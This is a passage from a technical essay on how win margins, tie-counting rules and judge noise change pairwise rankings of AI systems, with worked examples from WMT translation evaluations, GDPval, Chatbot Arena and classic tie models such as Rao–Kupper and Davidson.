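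Gemini leads under WildBench's two-to-one ratio, but the order changes at a ratio of 2.5, so Claude leads under Arena-Hard's three-to-one ratio. For verifiability, the order changes at about 2.2, so the two benchmarks' ratios give different leaders there too. These gaps are small given the number of physicians' ratings, and I wouldn't choose a clinical tool based on either. Still, two reasonable sets of weights, both in use, can produce different leaders from the same verdicts.

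Other evaluations have found that weighting preferences by strength did not change their conclusions. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's language model, describes human comparisons on a five-option scale. Cohere counted slight and strong preferences alike, and found that scoring over the full scale left the model rankings unchanged. This is reassuring about graded weights but is weaker evidence about a stricter margin, because a weighted score includes N(1) and can agree with it even when N(2) favors the other system. In the example with 200 narrow wins and 50 larger losses for A, weights of 1 and 2 still put A ahead, though B leads at m = 2. Yorke also reached the same conclusions with Arena-Hard's weights as with evenly spaced ones, but those conclusions concerned how much a score changed when the judge's instructions changed.

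Some football ratings multiply the reward for a win by a factor that grows with the score difference. Moreland and Superdock object to such weights because nothing obvious determines what they should be, so each forecaster has to invent them.

Kargi and Salinas convert the judge's score difference, s, into a probability that the first answer is better, 1/(1 + e^(−βs)). They estimate β from data and fit the Bradley–Terry model to these probabilities instead of to wins, ties and losses. A small β keeps every probability near one half, so credit grows almost in proportion to the difference. A large β pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so even a small difference counts as nearly a full win or loss. A β between these extremes amounts to averaging over every margin, with most of the weight on small ones.

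If we use the level differences in the 400-prompt example as s, A's average probability of being better is 51.0% at β = 1 and 47.3% at β = 2, and A loses its lead at about β = 1.3. So the choice of β can decide the ranking, much as the choice of margin can. But Kargi and Salinas can justify their value of β by maximum likelihood, while few evaluators have a similar justification for their margin.

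### When no margin can reverse the result

Some results are safe from the choice of margin. Suppose that at every size A's gains are at least as frequent as its losses: it is one level better at least as often as one level worse, two levels better at least as often as two levels worse, and so on. Then no margin can put B ahead. The proof is short, because N(m) is a sum over all sizes k from m upwards:

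N(m) = [P(D = m) − P(D = −m)] + [P(D = m + 1) − P(D = −(m + 1))] + …

By assumption no bracket is negative, so the sum can't be negative either. A larger margin only drops brackets from the front.

The 400 prompts fail this condition at size 1, where A has 180 losses and no gains. But failing it doesn't guarantee a reversal, because A can be behind among one-level differences and still lead at every margin if its lead among larger differences is big enough. The exact requirement is weaker. A must gain m or more levels at least as often as it loses m or more, so that N(m) ≥ 0 at every margin m.

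Checking that requirement settles more than the choice of margin. For any set of weights, A's weighted score is

w₁ × N(1) + (w₂ − w₁) × N(2) + (w₃ − w₂) × N(3) + …

If the weights are never negative and never shrink as the difference grows, every multiplier in this sum is zero or more. If every N(m) is also zero or more, every such weighting scheme either puts A ahead or gives a draw, whether it counts a large win double or triple. Conversely, if B is ahead at some margin m, then B is also ahead under at least one acceptable scheme, the one that gives differences below m a weight of 0 and differences of m or more a weight of 1.

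Symmetry gives another guarantee. Suppose A is better by a common amount δ, and the prompts scatter around that amount symmetrically, so that D = δ + E and E is as likely to be +x as −x. For a positive δ,

N(m) = P(E ≥ m − δ) − P(E ≤ −m − δ).

By symmetry, the last term equals P(E ≥ m + δ). Subtracting it leaves P(m − δ ≤ E < m + δ), the share of prompts whose scatter falls in that interval. This share can't be negative, so A wins at least as often as the other system at any margin.

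If the scatter also follows a bell curve, the lead shrinks as the margin grows. With δ = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, A's net win rate is 24.2% at m = 1 and 6.1% at m = 2. In the clinical study, OpenEvidence's lead for accuracy also shrank at the stricter margin but did not reverse. A system that is a little better across the board should have a smaller lead at a stricter margin, so the drop isn't evidence that its advantage was illusory.

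The ranking can reverse only if the score differences are lopsided, which can happen for ordinary reasons. Because a rating scale has a maximum, a system that usually earns a 4 out of 5 can rise by only one level but fall by three. A system that usually writes slightly better answers but sometimes refuses a reasonable request or stops halfway through will have many narrow wins and a few large losses. It will look best at m = 1 and may look worst at m = 3.

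The sign can also change more than once. Suppose that on another 400 prompts, A is one level better on 160, two levels worse on 140, three levels better on 60, and equal on 40.

| Margin | A's wins | A's losses | N(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 140 | +20% |
| 2 | 60 | 140 | −20% |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | +15% |

Raising the margin can reverse the result more than once. Here, A leads, trails and then leads again as the margin rises. Its average advantage is 0.15 levels, the same as in the main example, but the margin curve has a very different shape. Li and colleagues found a similar dip in simulated trial data, where net benefit was positive at two thresholds but slightly negative between them.

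### Three systems

With three systems, a margin can let two of them tie with the third but not with each other, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose systems X, Y and Z earn levels 1, 2 and 3 on one prompt. At m = 2, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but Z beats X.

Wins carry over from one comparison to the next, though ties may not. If a win requires a margin of at least two levels, and Z beats Y and Y beats X, then Z is at least four levels above X and so beats X too. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a semiorder, and psychologists first used it to describe people who can't perceive very small differences. Someone might not be able to tell 10 grams of sugar from 11, or 11 from 12, and still taste the difference between 10 and 12.

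This kind of inconsistency differs from the circular preferences that *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* measured. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that study found non-transitive verdicts on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were close. Position bias and weak reasoning by the judge contributed, so a better judge should produce fewer non-transitive verdicts. A better judge won't make ties transitive, because the margin allows A to tie B and B to tie C while A beats C.

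In practice, a large margin can hide a slow decline. Suppose a developer tests each new release against the previous one at m = 2, and every release is one level worse than the last. Every test ends in a tie on every prompt, even though the product is two levels worse after two releases. Comparing every release with one fixed earlier version would reveal the decline at the second release.

With a fixed baseline, the ranking can depend on which system is the baseline. If Y is the baseline in the example with levels 1, 2 and 3, then X and Z both tie with it at m = 2 and rank equally, although Z beats X by two levels. If X is the baseline, Z ranks ahead of Y. Kargi and Salinas warn that a baseline far above or below the candidates produces nearly one-sided results, which barely distinguish them. With a margin, a baseline close to the candidates can also fail to distinguish them, because most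 comparisons may be ties. Lin and colleagues compare each model with three baselines at different levels of performance, which also helps with this problem because two candidates that tie with one baseline may get different results against another.

A larger margin can also reverse the ranking of a consistent system and an erratic one when both are compared with the same baseline. Suppose that, over 100 prompts, the consistent system is one level better than the baseline on 50 and equal to it on 50, while the erratic system is two levels better on 50 and one level worse on 50. With a one-level margin, both systems have 50 wins, but the consistent system has no losses and the erratic one has 50. With a two-level margin, the consistent system ties on all 100 prompts, while the erratic one has 50 wins and 50 ties.

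| System | Average difference from baseline | N(1) | N(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | +0.5 | +50% | 0% |
| Erratic | +0.5 | 0% | +50% |

The consistent system is far ahead at m = 1, but the erratic one is far ahead at m = 2. Both systems' differences from the baseline are symmetric around +0.5, so neither system can fall behind the baseline at any margin. However, this symmetry doesn't determine how the two systems rank against each other, so their order can change with the margin.

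The two systems had to swap places because both margin curves add up to the same average, 0.5. If one curve is higher at some margin, it must be lower at another. The same is true of any two systems with equal averages against a baseline, unless their curves are identical. Systems with nearly equal averages can also swap places, and these are the systems evaluators most need help telling apart.

The two systems draw at both margins when we compare them directly. The differences between their levels depend on which prompts each system did well on, but every possible arrangement gives as many one-level wins as one-level losses, and as many two-level wins as two-level losses. Comparing each system with the shared baseline therefore gave one or the other a large lead, depending on the margin, even though neither leads in a direct comparison.

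### Which result is right?

In the 400-prompt example, which system is better depends on how we compare them. On a prompt chosen at random, B is more likely to give the better answer, by 45% to 30%. But A's answers are better by 0.15 levels on average, provided that every step on the scale counts equally. A is also more often better by at least two levels, since B never is.

Counting every win, however narrow, suits a choice in which small differences matter each time and no single answer matters much. Someone who asks an assistant everyday questions and notices which answer reads better will mostly prefer B's. Requiring a larger margin suits work where someone repairs small faults anyway. An editor who revises every draft may fix a one-level weakness in a minute but have to rewrite a draft that is two levels worse, so B's 180 narrow wins save little time and its 120 losses add a lot of work.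 When the effects of small faults add up over many uses, the average difference in level is closer to what matters to the buyer, but only to the extent that the levels track those effects.

Kargi and Salinas point out that a slight but stable preference between two strong models is useful for ranking them, and that turning it into a tie discards that information. Counting it as a full win overstates the preference. When they used probabilities, the AI judges' ratings differed from ratings based on human votes by an average of 17.9 Elo points. With ordinary wins, ties and losses, the average difference was between 27.5 and 63.4 points, depending on the judge.

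I think that is good evidence for keeping the size of a judge's preference, but it doesn't show that large wins deserve more weight in the final ranking. The size of the AI judge's preference helped predict how often people would prefer a model, but the human votes were only wins, ties and losses, with no record of how strongly anyone preferred an answer. Someone who cares about how much better the answers are would need to predict something other than these votes.

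The margin and the average depend on the size of a difference, not on where it falls on the scale. If A scored 5 and B scored 3 on the 120 prompts where A gained, B's answers were still acceptable, and B's more frequent narrow wins may be the better guide. If A scored 3 and B scored 1, B gave a useless answer to 30% of the prompts. D is +2 on those prompts in both cases, so every figure calculated from D is the same. An evaluator can check which case applies from separate ratings of each answer, but not from a judge's verdict of "much better" alone.

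A net win rate also only helps a developer choose one system for every prompt. A is better on 120 prompts and B on 180, and these may be different kinds of prompt. If a developer could predict which system would do better on each prompt and always used that system, the answers would be on average 0.6 levels better than B's alone and 0.45 levels better than A's alone. Both gains are larger than the 0.15-level difference between the two systems.

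## How does the way ties are counted affect the ranking?

A larger margin turns wins and losses into ties, so the result depends more on how much a tie is worth. With only two systems, though, the usual tie rules always agree on which is ahead. Each rule either drops ties or gives both systems the same credit for them, whether that is nothing, half a win or a full win, so system A leads system B exactly when A wins more prompts than it loses.

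Whether we count wins alone or wins plus ties, the system with the higher figure is ahead, as long as both figures use the same rule. Comparing A's figure with 50% instead of with B's can mislead. With 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses, A wins fewer than half the prompts but is ahead. With 35 wins, 20 ties and 45 losses, A wins or ties 55% of the prompts but is behind. If t is the share of ties, two evenly matched systems each get (1 − t)/2 on wins alone and (1 + t)/2 on wins plus ties, so with 20% ties the break-even points are 40% and 60%.

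### Ranking several systems

Different ways of counting ties can produce different rankings when evaluators rank systems by their results against a baseline or a pool, because one system may tie far more often than another. Suppose X and Y each answer 100 prompts, and a judge compares both with the same baseline.

| Rule | X (40 wins, 20 ties, 40 losses) | Y (30 wins, 45 ties, 25 losses) | Leader |
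|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 40% | 30% | X |
| Wins or ties | 60% | 75% | Y |
| Half credit | 50% | 52.5% | Y |
| Decisive comparisons only | 50% | 54.5% | Y |

X wins more often than Y but also loses more often. The wins-or-ties rate is 100% minus the loss rate, so it ranks systems by how rarely they lose. If a tie counts as c wins, X scores 40 + 20c and Y scores 30 + 45c, which are equal at c = 0.4. Half credit (c = 0.5) is just above that point, so Y's lead under it is small.

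Raising the margin can create this disagreement. Suppose the counts in the table come from m = 2. X was ahead by one level in ten of its 20 ties and behind by one level in the other ten, while Y was ahead by one level in 25 of its 45 ties and behind by one level in the other 20. At m = 1 there are no ties, X has 50 wins and 50 losses, Y has 55 wins and 45 losses, and every rule puts Y first. At m = 2, counting only wins puts X first, but the other three rules still put Y first.

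Half credit and the decisive win rate can also rank systems differently. A system's decisive win rate is 1/(1 − t) times as far from 50% as its half-credit rate, where t is the share of ties. Suppose one system has 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses, and another has 65 wins, no ties and 35 losses. The second is ahead under half credit, 65% to 60%, but the first is ahead on decisive win rate, 75% to 65%, although its 75% is based on only 40 of its 100 prompts.

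### "Better than or equal to" in translation workshops

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem in the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, an annual competition in which people judged 148 systems in 2011 (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2011, *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*). In the 2010 competition, each annotator saw a source sentence, a reference translation and five systems' outputs, and ranked the outputs from best to worst with ties allowed. Each ranking gave ten pairwise comparisons. A system's official score was the share of its comparisons in which it was "better than or equal to" its opponent, which is the wins-or-ties rate.

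In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) recalculated the English–Czech results from the published judgments. The second and third columns below are their figures for the top six of twelve systems, and the other columns follow from those two.

| System | Better or equal | Better | Ties | Half credit | Decisive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online B | 70.4% | 49.1% | 21.3% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
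| CU-Bojar | 65.6% | 45.0% | 20.6% | 55.3% | 56.7% |
| UEdin | 62.2% | 39.6% | 22.6% | 50.9% | 51.2% |
| PC-Trans | 62.1% | 49.4% | 12.7% | 55.8% | 56.6% |
| CU-Tecto | 60.1% | 44.1% | 16.0% | 52.1% | 52.5% |
| Eurotrans | 54.0% | 39.3% | 14.7% | 46.7% | 46.1% |

When ties earn no credit, PC-Trans rises from fourth to first and UEdin falls from third to fifth. CU-Bojar leads PC-Trans by 3.5 points on the official score but trails it by 4.4 when only wins count. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole swing, since each system had about 1,500 comparisons. Bojar and colleagues point to how similar the systems were. PC-Trans was a commercial product, tuned by hand over many years, and its output differed noticeably from the other systems' output, so annotators seldom marked it as tied.

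A score that counts ties as wins depends on which other systems are entered. Suppose a system wins or ties 60% of its comparisons against each of nine opponents, and then someone enters an exact copy of it. The two copies always tie, so the original's score rises to 64% although its translations haven't changed. Something similar seemed to happen in the preliminary 2011 results, where four similarly built systems had better official scores than CU-Tecto but won less often.

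Bojar and colleagues recommend dropping ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. An exact copy of a system can't affect that system's score, because it adds only ties. On this measure, CU-Bojar scores 56.7% and PC-Trans 56.6%, too close to rank from rounded figures. Counting each tie as half a win puts PC-Trans ahead by about half a percentage point, which is well within chance. The two systems were about equally good by both measures. The official score and the wins-only score each gave one of them a clear lead because of how often it tied.

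The 2011 workshop also used its ranking of systems to test how well 21 automatic metrics matched human judgment, so a tie rule that reorders the systems can change which metric looks best.

### GDPval's wins and ties

The same choice affects the headline results of GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI work with that of human professionals. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Thinking was its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level", because it beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. An appendix gives two other counts. The ties and losses below are calculated by subtraction.

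| Count | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking won slightly fewer than half of its comparisons with professionals but lost only 29.1%, so it was ahead however ties were counted, while GPT-5 was always behind. The claim of expert-level performance therefore holds under every count, but the size of the advantage depends on how ties are counted. Ties account for 17.8 points of the 32.1-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking.

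The gap between the two GPT-5.2 models depends even more on the counting rule. It is 3.2 points if ties count as wins and 10.2 points if only clear wins count. This matters to buyers because OpenAI charged twelve times as much per token for Pro as for Thinking. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated the "no ties" figures, but for all three models they are within a point of the result from counting each tie as half a win. If OpenAI made graders choose a winner, the graders chose GPT-5.2 Thinking in about 53% of the comparisons that would otherwise have been ties.

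People can easily misreport a combined win-and-tie rate as a win rate. Fortune (2025) accurately reported that the model "met or exceeded" expert performance 70.9% of the time. But in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, wrote that it "wins 71% of the time".

Fortune also gave wins-or-ties figures for two rivals, 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because these figures combine wins and ties, they don't show whether either model beat the professionals more often than it lost to them. Gemini 3 Pro lost 46.7% of its comparisons, so if more than 6.6% were ties, it lost more often than it won. For Claude Opus 4.5, the threshold is 19.2%. The tie rates in the table run from 3.3% to 21.1%, so either model could have won more often than it lost, or the reverse. The original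 *GDPval* headline figure is easier to interpret. Graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professionals' or better, so it lost the other 52.4% and was behind however ties are counted.

The public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate. Epoch AI, a research group, charts the win rate by default and offers the wins-plus-ties rate in a menu, so its default chart and OpenAI's headline use different rules. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares AI models with one another on the same tasks and converts the results to Elo ratings, so its ranking doesn't use the human work as a baseline.

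Which count is right depends on what happens to the work next. *GDPval* estimates how much time a professional saves by trying the model once, reviewing the output and redoing the task if the output isn't good enough. The formula is

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H),

where H is the time a professional needs, M the model's time, R the time for the review and w the model's win rate. *GDPval* defines w as the share of outputs rated better than the human work, but its value for GPT-5 is 39.0%, much closer to the later wins-or-ties figure of 38.8% than to the 35.5% for clear wins.

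How ties are counted hardly matters for GPT-5, which has so few of them, but it does matter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The average task took a professional 404 minutes, and the average review took 109 minutes. If the model is 11 times as fast as a professional, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.5 when ties count as good enough and about 1.2 when they don't. Counting wins and ties together is better for this purpose, because nobody needs to redo work that is as good as an expert's.

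Counting only wins and ties as successes may even be too strict, because usable work that narrowly loses earns no credit. When other experts examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they rated the work bad or catastrophic only about 29% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* describes its wins-or-ties rule as conservative about partial credit, which is fair for usable work that narrowly lost. However, an employer who would switch to AI only for better work should count only clear wins.

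### Estimating the tie zone from the data

Statistical models of pairwise comparisons can treat a tie as an outcome of its own and estimate from the data how close two systems must be to produce one. Two classic models, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), extend the Bradley–Terry model in this way. In Rao and Kupper's version,

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the systems' strengths and ν is at least 1. Dividing top and bottom by e^(sᵢ) gives

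P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ − log ν))).

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula with log ν subtracted from i's advantage. The same amount is subtracted from j's advantage when calculating the probability that j beats i, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. In effect, the judge perceives the difference in strength with some random error and calls a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than log ν, which acts as a margin on the hidden strength scale.

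Two equally strong systems tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1). If they tie 20% of the time, ν is 1.5 and log ν is about 0.41, which is roughly 70 points on the scale where 400 points means 10-to-1 odds.

An evaluator chooses m, while fitting the model estimates ν from how often ties occur. If the level differences follow the bell-shaped logistic curve that the model assumes, raising m increases ν and leaves the estimated strengths unchanged. If the differences are lopsided, that assumption fails and the ranking can still reverse. With only two systems, the model always ranks the one with more wins first, so in the earlier example with 400 prompts it would rank B first at m = 1 and A first at m = 2.

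Davidson's model is

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ) + ν √(e^(sᵢ) e^(sⱼ))),

with the last term in the denominator divided by the whole denominator as the probability of a tie. Here ν = 0 means no ties, and equal systems tie 20% of the time at ν = 0.5. The odds of i winning rather than losing are e^(sᵢ)/e^(sⱼ) whatever ν is, so the strengths keep their Bradley–Terry meaning for decisive comparisons. In Rao and Kupper's model those odds also depend on ν.

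Suppose Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model both give equally strong systems a 20% chance of a tie. If one system is stronger by 1 on the strength scale, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 64% wins, 16% ties and 20% losses for that system. Davidson's model predicts 60% wins, 18% ties and 22% losses.

The models also count ties differently. In Davidson's formula, a win contributes the winner's full e^s and a tie contributes the square root of each system's e^s, so a tie counts as half a win for each system. When every pair of systems meets equally often, this gives exactly the half-credit ranking. In Rao and Kupper's model, the probability of a tie is ν² − 1 times the product of the two systems' chances of winning. Fitting the model therefore counts a tie as one win for each system, both against the handicap. Chatbot Arena does the same without the handicap when it counts a tie as both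 a win and a loss.

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested both models on about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, 20.4% of them ties. With a single ν for all 129 chatbots, the models' errors on ties exceeded 10%, because some pairs tie much more often than their strengths suggest and one parameter can't account for that. They then gave each pair its own threshold, the sum of a contribution from each chatbot. This reduced the error on ties by a factor of about 100 and also improved the fit to wins and losses.

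Part of that improvement comes from flexibility, since the featured version uses 2,580 tie parameters, 20 for each chatbot, to describe 3,455 pairs. The better fit had little effect on the order of the leading chatbots, which stayed stable across the statistical models compared, though lower ranks moved more. Rankings depended mainly on whether a model allowed for correlations between chatbots' performances. The detailed tie model may not be worth the trouble for someone who only wants to know which chatbots are best, but it is useful for predicting how often two particular chatbots will tie.

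### What does a tie mean?

Both classic models assume that ties become more common as two systems get closer in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned that assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using about 160,000 votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena and related sites. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Standard rating methods move two systems' ratings closer together after a tie, which makes sense only if a tie is evidence that the systems are equally good.

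Tang and colleagues went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. They tested four rating systems, each with the usual updates and again with no updates after draws. Skipping those updates improved accuracy by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though the systems still had to predict draws. With Elo ratings on one dataset, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data.

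A question's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the gap between the two models' ratings did. GPT-4.1 labelled 3,000 of the questions for both properties. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Two competent models will both name the capital of France correctly, so a draw on that question doesn't show which is better at harder ones. The rating gap made little difference to the chance of a draw, except in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, where draws were 4–11% less likely.

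Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a stronger link between closeness and ties on the same platform. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among the pairs closest to even. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and the leader's advantage was −0.575. The two findings are hard to fully reconcile, but the studies measured closeness differently, and their tie rates are so far apart that they probably counted different votes as ties. The effect of easy questions can also be real whether or not close pairs tie more.

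One likely source of the difference is the platform's "both are bad" option. Voters can choose either answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and analysts often merge the last two. A tie describes the difference between the answers, whereas "both are bad" means that neither is good enough. For example, if a voter's minimum acceptable score is 3 out of 5, answers scoring 1 and 2 are both bad, even though a required margin of 1 would give the second answer a win.

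In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted ties and "both are bad" votes separately. They studied 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed the same. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. These extra votes replaced decisive ones, but the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The same voters became harsher over time, so new voters with higher standards can't fully explain the rise.

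This drift would affect the tie rules very differently. Suppose the stronger of two unchanged models always gets 60% of decisive votes, ties stay at 15%, and "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3%. If an analyst merges "both are bad" votes with ties, the stronger model's results change as follows.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Wins or ties | 72.2% | 75.3% |
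| Half credit | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| Decisive comparisons only | 60.0% | 60.0% |

With "both are bad" votes counted as ties, the wins-or-ties rate goes up because voters are less satisfied. The weaker model's rate also rises, from 58.3% to 63.0%. The simplest remedy is to count "both are bad" votes separately from ties and treat them as information about quality.

A tie can also come from a judge's inconsistency. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a language model to argue about moral dilemmas by having it judge pairs of its own arguments. They showed the language model each pair in both orders, scored the pair as a tie if the preferred argument changed with the order, and fed the results into Rao and Kupper's model.

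On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, the small judge model left 33.5% of pairs unresolved but explicitly called a tie in only 3.6%. A larger judge left 10.7% unresolved. Even where people had the strongest preferences, the small judge changed its answer depending on the order in 22.7% of pairs, compared with 2.6% for the larger judge. An estimate of ν from the small judge's results would therefore mostly reflect that judge's sensitivity to order, rather than how large a difference can be without people noticing it.

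### How ties change the number of judgments needed

Lee also tested how tie rules affect the number of votes needed to detect a difference. For each pair of models, Lee measured the system-level gap as the distance between the leader's win rate and 50%. Lee then found the gap size that only a tenth of pairs fall below and estimated how many votes would give a 90% chance of detecting it.

| How ties count | Gap | Judgments needed |
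|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Half a vote to each side | 10.5 points | 300 |
| All against the first model in the pair | 9.3 points | 385 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Lee gives the first gap as 8.2 points, which would require 395 judgments. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the exact numbers.

Even the difference between the first two rows is partly an artefact. The figure of 186 counts only decisive judgments, and with 21.1% ties, an evaluator would have to collect about 236 votes to get that many. The figure of 300 is too high because the calculation assumes that half-votes vary as much as whole votes. Half credit shrinks the gap by a factor of 1 − t, but it also shrinks the variance of each vote by the same factor, so it gives the evaluator exactly as much evidence as dropping the ties. About 236 votes are therefore enough under either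 rule.

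## What does noise in the judgments do to wins near the margin?

A judge may give the same answer a 4 the first time and a 3 the second, so a prompt near the margin can be a win on one run and a tie on the next. The examples so far leave out this noise. How often it changes a result depends mostly on how large it is compared with the margin.

### A simple model of a noisy judge

Let δ be the true difference in quality between A's answer and B's on one prompt, in levels. Suppose the judge is right on average but makes some random error each time, so that

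D = δ + noise,

where the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. If the judge rates the two answers separately, both ratings contribute noise. When the two errors are independent, their variances add, so σ is √2 (about 1.41) times the standard deviation of one rating.

If m is the margin and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre, then

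P(win) = Φ((δ − m)/σ)

P(loss) = Φ((−δ − m)/σ)

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie.

If the two answers are equally good, δ is zero and every win or loss is a mistake. The chance of this mistake is called the false decisive rate and equals 2Φ(−m/σ). The table also gives the test–retest disagreement, which is the share of prompts whose result changes when the same judge setup runs again on the same outputs. If all prompts have the same win, tie and loss probabilities, it equals 1 − P(win)² − P(tie)² − P(loss)².

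| m/σ | False decisive rate | Test–retest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 31.7% | 48.4% |
| 1.5 | 13.4% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

With a margin of σ, almost a third of comparisons between equally good outputs produce a winner, and nearly half give a different result when rerun. With a margin of 2σ, fewer than one in twenty produces a winner.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two AI judges rated each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, which makes σ about 0.85.

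Because those ratings are whole numbers, a recorded difference of one level stands for anything from about 0.5 to 1.5. The formulas therefore work better with m − 0.5 in place of m. With this correction, the ratings of two equally good answers would differ more than half the time, and by at least two levels about 8% of the time. These figures are rough because the study pooled the noise over all questions, and because the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left more room for errors below the true rating than above it.

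### A margin on ratings is not a margin on quality

Suppose A's answer is truly half a level better on every prompt, with σ = 1 and a margin of 1. The true difference is always below the margin, so a perfect judge would record only ties. The noisy judge gives A a win on 30.9% of prompts and a loss on 6.7%, for a net win rate of about 24%.

The bell-curve example in the section on reversals also gave 24%, but there the true differences varied from prompt to prompt. The two cases produce the same ratings in a single run. An evaluator can tell them apart only by running the judge again, because only the noise changes between runs.

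Noise also makes the judge miss some wins that A should get. If A's answer is better by exactly the margin, the judge records a win only half the time. With σ = 1, A's true advantage must exceed the margin by about 1.3 levels for A to win 90% of the time.

Counting only wins by a larger margin does not necessarily fix this. The next table gives the test–retest disagreement for prompts with different true differences, again with σ = 1. "No margin" means that any difference counts.

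| True difference δ | No margin | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 52.2% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 4.4% | 26.7% |

With no margin, results are least stable on prompts where the answers are equally good, and they switch between a win and a loss. With a margin of 2, results on those prompts are fairly stable, but prompts with a true difference of two levels switch between a win and a tie about half the time. Whether the larger margin reduces total disagreement therefore depends on how many prompts have a true difference close to two levels.

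A larger margin makes changes in the verdict between runs less severe. For equally good answers, the chance that two runs produce opposite winners falls from 50% with no margin to 5% at m = 1 and 0.1% at m = 2.

Changes between a win and a tie don't cancel out as fully as changes between a win and a loss. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that inconsistency on close pairs is expected and does little damage to a ranking. They had six AI models compare pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays that people had already rated, showing each pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. Across the models and both collections, consistency on the distant pairs strongly predicted how well a model reproduced the human ranking (a correlation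 of 0.90), while consistency on the close pairs predicted it only weakly (0.25).

Brocai and Becker's argument works well when every preference counts as a win, because the judge's mistakes on equal answers favour each side equally often. But when A's answer is truly better by exactly m, noise can turn A's win into a tie and almost never improves A's result. Those losses cancel only if B's answer is better by about m on about as many prompts. Brocai and Becker also ranked texts that often differed a lot in quality, whereas two leading AI systems may give answers of similar quality to most prompts.

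Noise can therefore change the expected result as well as make it less certain. In the earlier example of 400 prompts, A was one level worse on 180, equal on 100 and two levels better on 120. To illustrate the effect, we can treat those as the true differences, add noise with σ = 1, and use the correction for whole-number levels.

| Measure | Without noise | Expected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| N(1) | −15.0% | −0.3% |
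| N(2) | +30.0% | +7.1% |
| Average level difference | +0.15 | +0.15 |

B's lead at m = 1 almost disappears because noise removes more of B's narrow wins than of A's two-level wins. More prompts wouldn't restore the lead; they would only bring the estimate closer to −0.3%. Noise doesn't affect the average level difference, because positive and negative errors cancel before anyone applies a margin.

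Averaging k independent ratings of each answer before subtracting the scores reduces σ by a factor of √k. With a margin equal to the original σ, four ratings per answer would cut the false decisive rate from 31.7% to 4.6%.

### Running the same judge again

Yorke tested how much a real judge changes its verdicts. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. Yorke kept the answers and the judge's version fixed and set the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

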